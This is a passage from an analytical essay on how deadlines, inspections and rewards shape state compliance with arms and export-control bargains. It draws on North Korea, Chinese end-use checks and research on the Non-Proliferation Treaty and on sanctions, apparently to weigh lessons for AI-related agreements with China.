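China changed its behaviour fastest over end-use checks, where the demand was precise, the reward came soon after compliance and refusal had known consequences. But this was also the smallest demand, since Beijing gave up much less by letting officials visit a few hundred importers than North Korea would have by abandoning a weapons programme. Although the result is good evidence that a deadline can secure access, it is weak evidence that one could make a government abandon something it considers vital.

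Access seems to have affected where states cheated. North Korea complied at the plants inspectors watched and broke its promise elsewhere, while China cut its sales of complete missiles more than its sales of parts. Both cases fit the idea that a state will choose the route least likely to be detected.

The timing of rewards is harder to judge. The repeated condition implies that a large reward still to come should discourage cheating, but North Korea pursued enrichment while the promised reactors were still unfinished. Nobody outside its leadership knows whether it put little value on the reactors, doubted that they would arrive, or doubted that anyone would discover the centrifuges.

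We can't estimate how often such bargains succeed from four chosen cases. Even if four bargains picked at random had all held, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 50%. These four were not picked at random, since they are well known partly because each led to a public dispute, and undiscovered deceptions could not be included. The features in the table also varied together, so we can't tell how well a deadline would have worked with a vaguer promise or a bigger demand.

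Larger studies avoid some of these problems. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty using data on many countries over several decades. Countries that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join, which would make the treaty look effective even if it did nothing. After adjusting for this, they still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is encouraging for agreements that combine inspections with benefits, as the treaty does by offering help with civilian nuclear power. But the result is an average over many countries, most of which had little prospect of building a bomb, and China's position in AI is very different.

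Research on sanctions is less encouraging about the threat to withdraw benefits. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 35%. Robert Pape re-examined the 40 in 1997 and accepted only five, mainly because he thought that in many of the others force had decided the outcome or the target had never conceded. Both counts may understate the effect of threats, because a government that gives in before sanctions begin usually doesn't appear in the data. Such counts could miss a success like China's decision to let inspectors in before the December 2022 deadline.
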